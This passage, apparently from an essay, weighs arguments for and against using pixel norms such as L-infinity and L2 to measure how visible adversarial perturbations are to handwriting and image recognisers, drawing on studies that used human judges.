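Researchers still have good reasons to use norms, and the experiments above don't show that they should drop them. A norm is exact, so anyone with the two images and the pixel scale gets the same number. SSIM also depends on the window and the constants, LPIPS on the network and the image size, and the judgments of a panel of readers on who took part and how they viewed the page.

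A fixed norm limit makes results comparable over time. Researchers could follow years of attacks on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network because the limit stayed the same, which they could not have done if a new panel of people had judged each attack.

Norms also make it possible to prove that a model resists adversarial changes. Such a proof has to cover every image within the limit, and under L-infinity that set is a range of values for each pixel. Nobody can precisely define the set of images that look unaltered to a bank clerk, so a proof cannot cover it.

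The case for norms is strongest when a model fails on a tiny change, because the norm then only has to show that the change is tiny, and at such sizes it usually can. Beerens and Higham made TrOCR misread a sentence with a perturbation of about 0.7 grey levels. That change is small by almost any measure, so it hardly matters here whether L2 matches human vision.

A small enough L-infinity budget also prevents an attacker from adding a legible stroke to blank paper. Sharif and colleagues concede that lower limits might be enough to ensure similarity, but that attacks might then stop working. Attacks on line recognisers can still work when the changes average less than one grey level, at least before pixel values are rounded.

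Finally, the alternatives have not proved good enough to replace norms. Sen and colleagues ran the same test on SSIM, earth mover's distance and network features, and the 3-norm fitted people's judgements better than any of them. Borji wants researchers to look beyond small perturbations but accepts that attacks using them are useful for some purposes, such as finding out how a system works.

### What the case leaves out

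The argument applies only to failures, since a recogniser that passes may still misread a shifted or slightly bent stroke. Published accuracies within a budget measure passing, which can mean little. FGSM never succeeded against the network that Salamati and colleagues trained at 0.05, but the search with people succeeded almost half the time.

The argument also needs the budget to be small, and the usual 0.3 for MNIST isn't.

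Changes with similar norms can differ in visibility. Under the same budget of 16 grey levels, people picked out the images from one attack nearly three times as often as those from another. This matters most for minimum-norm attacks, which researchers rank by the size of the change they need. On handwriting, such a ranking favours a faint haze over a moved stroke, even though readers may notice the haze and miss the stroke.

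Researchers probably keep using norms as much from habit as from argument. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024), a survey, calls norms unreliable for judging visibility but lists them among the usual ways to measure it. Sen and colleagues found that 27 of 32 papers on attacks used pixel norms. About half of the 27 used them because earlier papers had, a fifth assumed without evidence that norms match perception, and the rest gave no reason.

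Sharif and colleagues recommend testing with people as well as reporting known measures until someone finds a better measure. They paid their 399 participants a dollar each for about six minutes, and Sen and colleagues paid 68 people five dollars each, so paying readers for a first test of altered handwriting might cost a few hundred dollars.
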